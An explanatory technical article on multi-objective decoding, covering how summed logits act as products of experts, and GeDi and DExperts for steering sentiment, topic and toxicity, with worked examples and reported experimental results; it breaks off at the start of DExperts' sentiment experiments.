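# Multi-objective decoding: steering text by combining the logits of several language models

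## What happens when the predictions of several language models are combined?

Multi-objective decoding steers the text a language model writes by combining its predictions with those of other language models. At each step, every model scores all the possible next words, and a weighted sum of the scores determines which word comes next. Whoever runs the system can adjust the weights for a single request without changing the models themselves. For example, if one model was trained on polite conversation and another on medical textbooks, they can give either one more or less influence over the text.

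Multi-objective decoding is also the name of a particular method, usually shortened to MOD. Related methods include GeDi, DExperts, proxy-tuning and model arithmetic. They differ in which models they combine and how they set the weights, but all use nearly the same arithmetic.

Steering of this kind appealed to researchers mainly because it avoided retraining. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, pointed to models with 175 billion and even 1.6 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and argued that retraining models of that size was becoming infeasible for most researchers. Expense was still an obstacle for Merchant and Levy (2025), who, in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, wanted to test financial predictions on past data with a model that held no information from after a chosen date. Training a large model from scratch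 would have been far too expensive, so they used two small models to correct a large model's predictions. They calculated that this increases the computation at each step from 2N to 2(N + 2n) operations, where N is the size of the large model and n that of each small one. For the models of 27 billion and 4 billion parameters in their finance tests, the increase is about 30 percent.

Prompting takes even fewer resources but gives less precise control. In *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) note that plain instructions are vague about degree (how formal is "formal"?) and that telling a model not to mention cats can make it more likely to mention them. In fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, the examples fix the strength of the effect. Changing it means training again, whereas the weight given to each model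 in a combination can be changed between requests.

A property that someone wants more or less of, such as positive sentiment or toxicity, is usually called an attribute. When a goal is easier to grade than to describe, researchers use a reward, a number that measures how well a response meets one objective.

### From scores to text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) gives vocabulary sizes of 50,295 tokens for Microsoft's Phi 2 and 151,665 for the Qwen 2.5 models. Given the text so far, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit is meaningful mainly in terms of how far it is above or below the others.

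A function called the softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

p(x) = exp(z(x)) / Σ exp(z(v))

Here z(x) is the logit of token x, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

Greedy decoding then takes the token with the highest probability, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the text, and the computation repeats on the longer text. According to *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), in open-ended writing, text chosen for its high probability tends to be repetitive and tedious, while sampled text drifts off topic as unlucky draws accumulate. One common remedy is to sample only from the more probable tokens. Another is to adjust the temperature, a number that divides all the logits before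 the softmax. A temperature above one flattens the distribution, and a temperature below one sharpens it. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes equivalent to greedy decoding.

### Adding logits multiplies probabilities

Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

log p(x) = z(x) − log Σ exp(z(v))

The last term is the same for every token, so at any one step a model's logits and log-probabilities differ only by a constant. Adding a constant to all the logits does not change the softmax, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Logits and log-probabilities are therefore interchangeable when combining models.

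Now take two models with logits z₁ and z₂ and give them the coefficients w₁ and w₂. Merchant and Levy work through the substitution for their own three-model formula, and the two-model case goes the same way:

softmax(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂) ∝ exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂) = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the product is rescaled to make the probabilities sum to one. A weighted sum of logits therefore corresponds to a product of the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its coefficient. Such a distribution is called a product of experts.

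Combining logits this way requires the models to share a vocabulary, because otherwise there is no way to know which logits to add together. Models from different developers generally don't share one. Merchant and Levy chose one of their small models because it split text into tokens the same way as the large one.

### Why multiply instead of averaging?

The obvious alternative is to average the probabilities. A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show how different the two rules are.

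| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Equal average | 0.405 | 0.19 | 0.405 |
| Equal-weight product (½ and ½) | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

For the product, tokens 1 and 3 each get √(0.80 × 0.01), or about 0.089, and token 2 gets √(0.19 × 0.19) = 0.19. These add up to 0.369, and dividing each by that total gives the last row.

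Under the average, each model's top choice remains more likely than token 2, whose probability doesn't change. Under the product, token 2 gets more than half of the probability, although neither model ranks it first. If A and B represent different objectives, sampling from the average will usually produce a token that serves one objective and fails the other badly. The product favours the token that is acceptable on both, which is normally the goal of steering.

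The product of experts goes back to *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002). Hinton describes averaging as picking one model at random and generating from it, and multiplying as having all the models generate independently and repeatedly until they produce the same thing. He was interested in complicated data such as images, where a product allows each expert to handle a single constraint. For sentences, one expert could check that the tenses agree, another that subject and verb agree in number, and a third could make "big red" more probable than "red big". None of them has to be a good model of language. An earlier technical report with the same title (Hinton, 2000) explains that anything that satisfies one constraint but violates the others is ruled out by its low probability under the other experts. An average can't do this, because it can never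 be sharper than the models in it.

For years before Hinton's work, statisticians had combined experts' judgements by taking a weighted average of their log-probabilities, a method called logarithmic opinion pooling. Hinton added a way to train the experts together. The steering methods mostly returned to the older approach of taking separately trained models and looking for good weights.

The difference between the two rules can be stated more neatly using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over tokens x drawn from P. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and KL(P‖Q) usually differs from KL(Q‖P). *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the product minimises the weighted sum of KL(combination‖model) over the individual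 models. The average minimises the same sum with the order reversed, KL(model‖combination).

In the three-token example, the divergence from the product to either model is 1.00, and from the average it is 1.22 (in natural logarithms). In the other direction, from either model to the combination, the divergence is 0.51 for the average and 0.73 for the product. The first direction heavily penalises a combination for putting probability where one of the models has almost none, and the second penalises it for leaving out something that is likely under one of the models. Chan and colleagues therefore call the product consensus-seeking and the average coverage-seeking. They illustrate consensus by giving GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplying the predictions. "James Baldwin" is a probable ending for the author prompt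 but an improbable one for the physicist prompt, so it gets a low score in the product.

Hinton quotes an older inequality that applies when all the models approximate the same true distribution and the weights are positive and sum to one. Under these conditions, the product is closer to the true distribution, in KL divergence, than the models are on average. The gain is log(1/Z), where Z is the total before rescaling (0.369 in the example, for a gain of about 1.0). When the models disagree, Z is small and the gain is large. However, the product can still be worse than the best model. For example, if model A were exactly right, mixing in B could only do harm.

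Chan and colleagues tested pairs of prompts and pairs of models on five tasks, from database queries to school mathematics, using Llama, Qwen and Phi models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Consensus-seeking rules such as the product consistently beat the averaging methods from earlier work. Combinations also usually beat the best single model, except on a multiple-choice test. Part of the result follows from how averaging works. An equal average over whole answers draws each answer from one of the models at random, so its expected accuracy is the average of their accuracies and can't exceed that of the better model.

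Chijiwa and colleagues got more mixed results when they averaged one token at a time and chose greedily, a setting in which that ceiling doesn't apply. On school mathematics problems, two models that scored 71.3 and 76.7 percent alone reached 81.1 percent under the product and 81.9 percent under the average. With a smaller pair, the product did slightly better, at 39.3 percent against 38.1 for the average. The product was also more fragile. When the researchers merged mismatched vocabularies by giving zero probability to any token that a model lacked, the product fell to 27.6 percent while the average stayed at 80.7, because a zero from either model makes the product zero. So for raw accuracy the choice is closer than the theory suggests. The case for multiplying in order to steer rests more on what the small table shows.

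### What the coefficients do

If two models make identical predictions p, their combination is p raised to the power w₁ + w₂, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. When the coefficients sum to one, the result is p again. When they sum to two, the combination squares every probability before rescaling, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Hinton similarly observes that an expert with a weight of 100 is equivalent to a hundred copies of it.

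If the coefficients in the three-token example are 1 and 1 instead of ½ and ½, the combined distribution is (0.15, 0.69, 0.15). With ¼ and ¼, it is (0.29, 0.42, 0.29). The balance between A and B is the same in all three cases, and only the sharpness changes. In general, using coefficients with a positive sum s is equivalent to rescaling them to sum to one and using a temperature of 1/s.

Someone who adds a third model with a positive coefficient, without changing the other two coefficients, also lowers the temperature, and may credit the new model with a change that any sharpening would have produced. The formula of Dekoninck and colleagues removes this effect by dividing by the sum of the coefficients. DExperts avoids it by adding one model's logits to the base model's and subtracting another's with equal strength, so the coefficients still sum to one.

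A negative coefficient divides by a model's probabilities instead of multiplying by them, which shifts probability from tokens that are likely under that model to tokens that are unlikely under it. With coefficients of 2 for A and −1 for B, the probability of token 1 rises from 0.80 under A to 0.997. These coefficients also sum to one, but the resulting distribution is much sharper than either model's. A sum of one guarantees only that predictions stay the same where the models agree, and subtraction exaggerates the differences elsewhere.

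Some differences between models' predictions are noise. Li and colleagues score each token by its log-probability under a large model minus its log-probability under a small one. In a passage where "1961" was the correct continuation, the token "NetMessage" scored highest, with a probability of 3 in a billion under the large model and 8 in 100 trillion under the small one. Both probabilities are negligible, but the first is about 37,500 times the second, and the score depends only on their ratio.

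Keeping the large model's own probability in the formula helps if the ratio isn't weighted too heavily. Multiplying 3 in a billion by that ratio once gives "NetMessage" a score of still only roughly 1 in 10,000, before rescaling. A stronger setting that multiplies by the ratio twice gives it a score of about 4. Any token on which the two models agree keeps its original probability, which is at most 1, so "NetMessage" would now score higher than all of them.

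Subtraction alone can also give a correct token too low a score. After "unic", both models assign a probability near 0.99 to the token that completes "unicorn", so the difference between them is close to zero and worse continuations score higher. Li and colleagues address both faults by first limiting the choice to tokens whose probability under the large model is at least a tenth of the top token's. This excludes "NetMessage" and, after "unic", leaves only the correct token. *PromptCD* (2026), which contrasts a model's predictions under a positive and a negative prompt, applies the same kind of filter for the same reason.

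When the coefficients are positive, a token to which one model gives a near-zero probability can hardly become likely, however high a probability the other models give it. Model arithmetic has a separate operation, the union, for this case.

Steering can push a model into gibberish, so researchers need to measure fluency, usually with perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, ideally not the one that wrote it. A perplexity of 25 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens at each step. Liu and colleagues used a larger version of GPT-2 to score text from a smaller one. Text from the unsteered model had a perplexity of 25.45, which is a baseline for judging how much steering adds. Lower perplexity is only roughly better, because always taking the most probable token produces repetitive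 text that also scores low.

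## How does GeDi use a small labelled model to guide a large one?

A classifier can take the place of one of the language models in a product. Suppose a classifier gives P(a|x), the probability that a text x has the attribute a. By Bayes' rule,

P(x|a) ∝ P(x) × P(a|x)

so multiplying a base model's probabilities by the classifier's should produce text with the attribute. The difficulty is the cost. An ordinary classifier takes one piece of text and returns one number. To compare the candidates for the next token, a program has to attach each of them to the text so far and run the classifier on every result. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so choosing a single token would take about 50,000 runs.

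*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) avoided this by altering the base model's internal state. The classifier in this method, PPLM, is either a list of words on a topic or a single layer with about a thousand parameters. At each step, PPLM works backwards through the language model to find a small change to the stored state that would make the attribute more probable. It applies the change and repeats the process three to ten times before picking a token. With the sentiment set to negative, GPT-2 continued "The potato" with a warning that potatoes can make you fat and even kill you.

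Unchecked, such changes soon produce unrealistic text that still scores well on the classifier. Dathathri and colleagues therefore penalise KL divergence from the unmodified predictions. They also sample from a product of the modified and unmodified predictions, using exponents that sum to 1, with 0.8 to 0.95 on the modified predictions. PPLM can handle several attributes at once, each with its own strength, but it is slow because it requires so much work on the base model.

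GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", computes the classifier's output for every candidate token with two runs of a small model. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues introduced it in *GeDi* (2020). They measured 0.095 seconds per token for GeDi, 0.060 for the unguided model and 3.116 for PPLM, so GeDi was about 33 times as fast as PPLM.

### Two control codes

GeDi relies on a class-conditional language model, which is an ordinary language model trained on texts that each begin with a label, called a control code, such as "positive" or "negative". The trained model's predictions depend on the code at the start of the text. The best-known example at the time was CTRL, a 2019 model with 1.6 billion parameters and more than 50 codes. People used CTRL to generate text directly, which required training a very large model and choosing the codes in advance.

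Krause and colleagues used a much smaller class-conditional model as a classifier. At each step, the model processes the text so far twice, once with the code for the wanted class (c) and once with the code for the unwanted class (c̄). Each run gives a probability for every possible next token. If a token is much more probable with the wanted code than with the unwanted one, choosing it makes the text more likely to belong to the wanted class.

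Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a probability. If the two classes are equally common,

P(c | x₁…xₜ) = P(x₁…xₜ | c) / [P(x₁…xₜ | c) + P(x₁…xₜ | c̄)]

The probability of a text under a code is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The program keeps the product for the tokens already written, so only the last factor differs from one candidate to the next. GeDi then multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate by this result, raised to a power ω:

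P(xₜ) ∝ P_base(xₜ) × P(c | x₁…xₜ)^ω

An invented example with a four-token vocabulary shows the effect. The labelled training texts were film reviews, and the text so far is "This is a", which fits both codes equally well.

| Next token | Base model | Positive code | Negative code | P(positive) | Guided, ω = 1 | Guided, ω = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| book | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
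| movie | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| wonderful | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| dull | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Sampling directly from the small model under its positive code would produce "movie" 68 percent of the time. In GeDi, this strong preference cancels out because it is the same under both codes, and only the difference between the codes affects the base model's output. This matters because labelled data often come from one narrow source, while people want to steer text about anything.

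### Length, strength and filtering

The formula becomes overconfident on long texts. If each of 100 tokens is just 1.1 times as probable under one code as under the other, the combined odds are nearly 14,000 to 1. Krause and colleagues correct for this by raising the probability of the text under each code to the power α/t, where t is the number of tokens so far and α is a scale that GeDi learns in training. (This α is not the steering strength, which has the same symbol.) Dividing by t replaces the accumulated evidence with the average evidence per token. With α = 1, the probability of the favoured code in the example falls from above 0.999 to 0.52. A larger α moves the classifier's probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

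The correction also gives each token less effect as the text grows. Suppose the text is evenly balanced between the classes, α is 1, and a candidate token is four times as probable under the wanted code as under the other. As the tenth token, it raises the probability of the wanted class from 0.50 to 0.535, but as the hundredth, only to 0.503. With ω = 1, these changes would increase the token's weight by 7 percent and 0.7 percent, which is too little to steer the text much.

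Krause and colleagues set ω to 30, which raises the tenth token's weight by a factor of 7.4 and the hundredth's by a factor of 1.23. An exponent of 30 is much less extreme than it sounds, because most of it offsets the division by t. Guidance still weakens as the text gets longer.

GeDi also removes some candidate tokens by setting their probability to zero. It ranks the tokens by the probability of the wanted class and keeps them from the top down until their combined probability under the guided distribution reaches a threshold ρ. It also keeps every token for which the wanted class has a probability above a second threshold, τ, since there is little reason to remove a token that would clearly leave the text in the right class.

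This filtering step can have more effect than the weighting. In the table, with ω = 1, ρ = 0.1 and τ = 0.8, the filter would keep only "wonderful" and remove "book", even though "book" had a probability of 0.80 under the base model. GeDi's filter removes tokens that don't fit the attribute, whereas the filter of Li and colleagues removes tokens that are implausible under the large model.

### Training the guide

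Ordinary language-model training is not ideal for producing a classifier. It reduces a loss, the average of −log P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, c) over the tokens of the labelled texts. Most tokens in a review are about equally likely whether the review is favourable or not, so a model can achieve a low loss while hardly distinguishing the classes.

Krause and colleagues add a second loss, −log P(c | x₁…x_T), where T is the length of the whole text. It is low when the Bayes calculation gives the correct label a high probability. Training minimises a mixture of the two:

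L = λ × L_generative + (1 − λ) × L_discriminative

With λ = 1, this is ordinary class-conditional training. Lower values emphasize telling the classes apart, which may make the small model worse at predicting text. Some loss is acceptable in GeDi because the fluency comes from the base model.

The second loss trains the guide to classify complete texts, but during generation the guide has to classify text that is still being written. FUDGE, a method from 2021, instead trains its classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the attribute.

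### How this differs from adding logits

GeDi looks very similar to adding the logits of one model and subtracting those of another, since both use the ratio of a token's probabilities under two conditions. The difference appears when the Bayes formula is written in terms of that ratio. Let

s = (α/t) × Σ log [P(xⱼ | x₁…xⱼ₋₁, c) / P(xⱼ | x₁…xⱼ₋₁, c̄)]

where the sum runs over all the tokens so far, including the candidate. Dividing the top and bottom of the Bayes formula by the numerator gives

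P(c | x₁…xₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

This is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that rises from zero to one and passes through 0.5 at s = 0. The logarithm of a candidate's guided probability, up to a constant, is therefore

log P_base(xₜ) + ω log sigmoid(s)

Adding logits would use the log-ratio itself instead of log sigmoid(s). The log-ratios of earlier tokens, which are the same for every candidate, would then cancel, and a token would get the same push wherever it appears. In GeDi they don't cancel, because the slope of log sigmoid(s) is 1 − sigmoid(s), which depends on s. At s = −4, when the text is clearly in the unwanted class, the slope is 0.98, and GeDi behaves almost exactly like logit addition with a strength of ωα/t. The slope falls to 0.5 at s = 0 and 0.02 at s = 4.

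So guidance fades once the text is already in the wanted class. This protects quality, since a clearly positive review doesn't need another "wonderful" in every sentence, and the base model can continue almost undisturbed. DExperts, which adds logits, applies the same strength throughout. But the fading also limits control. Sigmoid(s) measures the certainty that the text belongs to a class, not how strongly it shows the attribute, so once certainty is high, stronger language barely increases it.

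Fading and averaging together can weaken GeDi's penalty on a slur late in a long text. For example, a text might have 199 harmless tokens and s at 4, followed by a slur that is 50 times as probable under the toxic code as under the non-toxic one. With α = 1, adding the slur lowers s by about 0.02, and even with ω = 30, the slur's weight falls by only about 1 percent. If training had set α to 20, the weight would fall by about 23 percent. The filter might not help either, because the text as a whole would still count as non-toxic with a probability of about 0.97. The main protection would then be that the base model was unlikely to produce the slur.

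### The original experiments

Krause and colleagues guided GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with class-conditional models of 345 million parameters. According to the formula Merchant and Levy used for their own two small models, this should take about 46 percent more computation per token. The measured time increased by 58 percent.

For sentiment, the researchers trained the guide on film reviews and tested it on 50 prompts from books, to see whether it could steer text on a subject outside its training data. Human raters gave unguided text an average positivity of 3.18, and text from the versions steered towards positivity between 3.65 and 3.85. When the researchers generated text directly with the class-conditional model, the stories drifted into film reviews. We would expect this from the small table, and it is good evidence for using the difference between the predictions under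 the two codes instead of either prediction alone.

The raters scored toxicity on a three-point scale. The unguided model averaged 1.45, and two guided versions averaged 1.17 and 1.13. If 1 is the lowest possible score, guidance removed 62 to 71 percent of the toxicity above that minimum. Krause and colleagues claimed that linguistic quality did not suffer.

Comparing every topic with every other would take one run of the guide per topic, so Krause and colleagues turned topic control into a yes-or-no question. They paired each training text with a topic word and a code for "true" or "false", depending on whether the word matched the text. Two runs are then enough for any number of topics, and a user can enter a topic word that was never a label in training. A guide trained on four news topics could steer towards new topics from a keyword alone, presumably because it had already learned what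 many such words mean during GPT-2's original training.

All these tests are small, and the decoding method limits what they show. Krause and colleagues used greedy decoding, which produces only one continuation for each prompt, so the tests don't cover less likely continuations. A toxic continuation with a probability of 1 in 20 might never appear in a greedy test but would appear regularly in a product that samples its text. The researchers also applied a repetition penalty of 1.2, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already occurred, to reduce repetition in greedy text. Because the penalty also changes the predictions, the quality results are harder to apply to a system without one.

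Later researchers compared GeDi with their own methods, which provides a partial check on how well it works. *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022) reports scores from separate classifiers for how well the text matched each attribute. GeDi beat PPLM clearly on topic (83.2 against 70.6 percent) but only slightly on sentiment (82.3 against 80.0) and on avoiding toxicity (94.9 against 93.2). Its text was also less predictable, with a perplexity of 81.6 against 63.2. A variant labelled "GeDi raw" scored higher on sentiment (88.4 percent) and topic (90.8), but its perplexity rose to 134.1.

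### Several attributes at once

To control more than one attribute, Krause and colleagues proposed multiplying several classification terms together. For two attributes, with an exponent for each, that would be

P(xₜ) ∝ P_base(xₜ) × P(c₁ | x₁…xₜ)^ω₁ × P(c₂ | x₁…xₜ)^ω₂

In theory, the fading of the guidance should help here, because it shifts the guidance toward whichever attribute is not yet established. If the text is already clearly positive (s = 4) but its topic is still undecided (s = 0), a given change in s counts about 28 times as much for the topic as for the sentiment, provided both have the same exponent.

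*A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) tested GeDi on three requirements at once: a sentiment, a news topic and the absence of toxicity. The paper used GeDi's own code but didn't explain how the terms were combined, so the test may not match the proposal exactly. The base model, a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, was much smaller than the one in the original experiments. It produced 1,400 texts from 35 prompts and eight combinations of attributes. The table compares the average scores with those for controlling one attribute at a time.

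| Attribute | Controlled alone (%) | Controlled with others (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 93.9 | 91.1 |
| Positive | 70.7 | 61.0 |
| World news | 73.4 | 70.7 |
| Sports | 85.7 | 74.6 |
| Business | 75.7 | 65.0 |
| Science and technology | 98.0 | 85.2 |
| Non-toxic | 94.9 | 94.2 |

Performance fell on every attribute. The small drop on toxicity means little, because the prompts were not designed to provoke toxic text, which made it easier to avoid.

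The averages don't show how much scores differed between combinations. Business scored 75.7 percent with negative sentiment, the same as it did alone, but only 54.3 percent with positive sentiment. Gu and colleagues note that business and world news are often bad news, so few natural sentences are both about business and positive. Positive sentiment did better with science and technology, where it scored 72.3 percent, slightly more than it did alone. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from asking for combinations that are rare in ordinary text. Any method that stays close to the base model's predictions would have this problem, though its effect varied among the methods compared with GeDi. Gu and colleagues' own method, which searches for examples where the attributes overlap, scored 91.7 percent for business with positive sentiment.

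GeDi's text had a perplexity of 116.6 in this test, against 28.4 for their method. One of GeDi's continuations for negative text about science included the claim that some weight "was unnecessary due to red fatherful neglect". For the same task, their method produced a disappointed film review. GeDi's two codes are meant to prevent this kind of drift from the topic.

GeDi did better with human raters than on perplexity. The raters gave it 3.08 out of 5 for fluency, below the 3.69 for the method of Gu and colleagues but well above the 2.26 for the older Contrastive Prefix, which had less than half of GeDi's perplexity. The raters agreed only moderately, but a gap of that size is a good reason not to rank methods by perplexity alone.

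A second test gave much worse results. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) extends GeDi to control sentiment and topic together, following a procedure from other researchers. The extended version scored 99.47 percent on sentiment but only 51.36 percent on topic, with a perplexity of 616.92. The pressure evidently did not shift from sentiment, which was already satisfied, to topic, which was not. Because the two tests used different set-ups, it is impossible to say how much of this result is due to GeDi itself and how much to the extension, but neither test supports the idea that multiplying the terms balances the attributes without further adjustment.

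## How does DExperts steer with one model to follow and one to avoid?

GeDi converts its guide's predictions into the probability that a text belongs to a class. DExperts skips that conversion and works with the logits directly. Liu and colleagues designed it around three separate language models: the base model, an expert fine-tuned on text with the wanted attribute, and an anti-expert fine-tuned on text with the unwanted one. At each step, all three process the same text. The program subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's and adds the difference to the base model's:

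P(x) = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α is the steering strength. At α = 0, the base model's predictions stay as they were. Since adding logits multiplies probabilities, the same rule can be written as

P(x) ∝ P_base(x) × (P⁺(x) / P⁻(x))^α

Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". A model trained on toxic text favours "her" over "his" as the next word. Neither word is offensive, so a list of banned words would miss the difference. The table shows invented probabilities for this prompt, using a three-token vocabulary.

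| Next token | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Expert ÷ anti-expert | Result, α = 1 | Result, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| his | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| a | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

For α = 1, multiplying each base probability by its ratio gives 0.167, 0.75 and 0.30, and dividing these by their sum, 1.217, gives the new probabilities. For α = 2, we square the ratios first. Each increase of 1 in α multiplies the odds of "his" against "her" by 7.5, from 0.6 at α = 0 to 4.5 at α = 1 and 33.75 at α = 2. The probability of "a" rises at α = 1 but falls from there at α = 2, even though its ratio is above one, because "his" has a larger ratio and gains faster.

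A negative α swaps the roles of the two models. At α = −1, the probability of "her" rises to 0.86. One pair of models can therefore steer sentiment in both directions. The same reversal can also make text more toxic, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs could be used to generate hateful text.

Unlike GeDi's steering, DExperts' steering doesn't weaken as the text gets longer. At α = 2, if a slur is 50 times as probable under the anti-expert as under the expert, DExperts divides its unnormalised probability by 2,500, even in a text so long that GeDi would barely penalise it.

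### Why the two models share a domain

DExperts trains both its toxicity expert and its anti-expert on online comments. Features that all comments share, such as an informal tone, therefore cancel in the ratio, just as the preference for "movie" did between GeDi's two codes.

Suppose the word "folks" has a probability of 0.01 under the base model and 0.05 under both the expert and the anti-expert, because commenters use it a lot. Its ratio is 1, so steering doesn't change its score. If the base model replaced the expert, the ratio would be 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, and α = 2 would make "folks" 25 times less likely relative to tokens with a ratio of 1. Steering would then push the text away from comments in general as well as from toxic ones.

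The expert therefore serves mainly as a baseline for comparison with the anti-expert. Liu and colleagues put "non-toxic" in quotation marks when describing the expert because they consider it impossible to obtain a model free of social biases.

### Why unlikely tokens are cut first

In the formula, only the ratio of a token's probability under the expert to its probability under the anti-expert matters, not how high or low each one is. This is less strict than Liu and colleagues' explanation, which says that a token needs a high probability under the base model and the expert, and a low one under the anti-expert. A token to which every model gives a very low probability, like "NetMessage" earlier, can have an enormous ratio, and a high α can then make it a likely choice.

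DExperts prevents this by cutting the base model's unlikely tokens before it combines the logits. The experiments used nucleus sampling, which keeps tokens in order of probability, highest first, until their total probability reaches a threshold, here 0.9. DExperts applies this rule to the base model's probabilities alone and sets the logits of all the other tokens to minus infinity. It then combines the base model's logits with those of the expert and anti-expert, and samples from the remaining tokens. In the table, DExperts keeps all three tokens because the first two add up to only 0.8.

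The program cuts unlikely tokens before it combines the logits, because a token like "NetMessage" could otherwise gain enough probability from the combination to be kept.

Cutting first also limits steering, because the expert can reorder the base model's candidates but can't add one. If a single token has a probability above 0.9 under the base model, it is the only candidate, and α has no effect at that step. If all the candidates are hostile, no value of α will produce a friendly one.

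### Avoiding toxic text

For the toxicity experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the expert and anti-expert on a public collection of comments labelled by human annotators. The anti-expert learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert from about 1.4 million that none had marked as toxic. The base model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters. The expert and anti-expert were small (124 million parameters), medium (355 million) or large (774 million).

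The test used 10,000 non-toxic sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts collection, with 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens sampled for each. The steering strength was 2.0. The Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, scored the continuations, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as toxic. The main measure was the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations for a prompt would be toxic.

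That measure is demanding because even if each continuation independently had only a 3 percent chance of being toxic, a set of 25 would include at least one toxic continuation 53 percent of the time. It also includes the less likely continuations that GeDi's original greedy tests left out.

| Method | Chance of a toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
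| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.094 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.58 | 25.39 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 40.61 | – |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.094 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.248 |
| DExperts, small | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.186 |
| DExperts, medium | 0.125 | 32.51 | 0.240 |
| DExperts, large | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.334 |

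(PPLM was so slow that its toxicity and perplexity figures come from only 1,000 of the prompts.)

The large version of DExperts cut the chance of a toxic continuation by three quarters, to 0.128, with a moderate rise in perplexity. GeDi's text was more toxic, and its perplexity was more than double that of GPT-2. The non-toxic expert alone was barely less toxic than GPT-2, so most of the improvement came from the contrast with the anti-expert. The size of the expert and anti-expert had little effect on toxicity, although the small pair produced less fluent text.

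The version with only an anti-expert uses the base model as its own expert, so the formula becomes softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻). It needs no examples of non-toxic comments and still produced less toxic text than GeDi. But perplexity rose to 52.02, and the variety of three-word sequences fell from 0.85 to 0.73 on a scale where 1 means no repeats. The mismatch between web text and comments is a likely reason, and Liu and colleagues also blame the weaker contrast.

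Human raters confirmed the direction of the result but found a much smaller difference. For 120 of the prompts, three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared single continuations from DExperts with single ones from the other systems. They judged DExperts less toxic than unsteered GPT-2 only 10 percent more often than the reverse, and rated the two equally fluent. The gap is small partly because a single continuation of a harmless prompt is usually harmless from either model, whereas the automatic measure is based on the most toxic of 25 continuations.

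DExperts needed little training data. Liu and colleagues retrained both models on smaller samples, down to 40,960 tokens each, or about 650 comments. Training on the smallest samples took about three minutes on one graphics processor. On 1,000 prompts, the pair trained on them reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level, and larger samples reduced it further. An organisation with its own definition of harmful language could plausibly collect 650 examples of it.

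DExperts also worked on GPT-3 Ada, which the researchers could reach only through OpenAI's paid API. The API returned log-probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, so DExperts reweighted those and sampled from them. The chance of a toxic continuation fell from 0.515 to 0.111. Liu and colleagues reported no perplexity for this test, so the effect on fluency is unknown. Proxy-tuning later also steered models using only their outputs.

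DExperts runs three models, so it took between 2.0 and 3.6 times as long as the unsteered model, depending on the size of the expert and anti-expert. With GPT-2 Medium as both expert and anti-expert, it was slightly faster than GeDi, whose guide was also GPT-2 Medium.

DExperts adds proportionally less computation as the base model grows. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) estimated computation instead of measuring time. By its estimate, DExperts with large experts triples the computation for GPT-2 Large but adds only 2 percent for a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters. The LLaMA figure is only an estimate of computation, since GPT-2 and LLaMA have different vocabularies and their logits can't simply be added.

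### Changing the sentiment

For sentiment, Liu and colleagues trained one model on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, using fewer than 5,000 reviews for each. They set α to 3.2 to steer towards positive text and to −3.2 to steer towards negative text.

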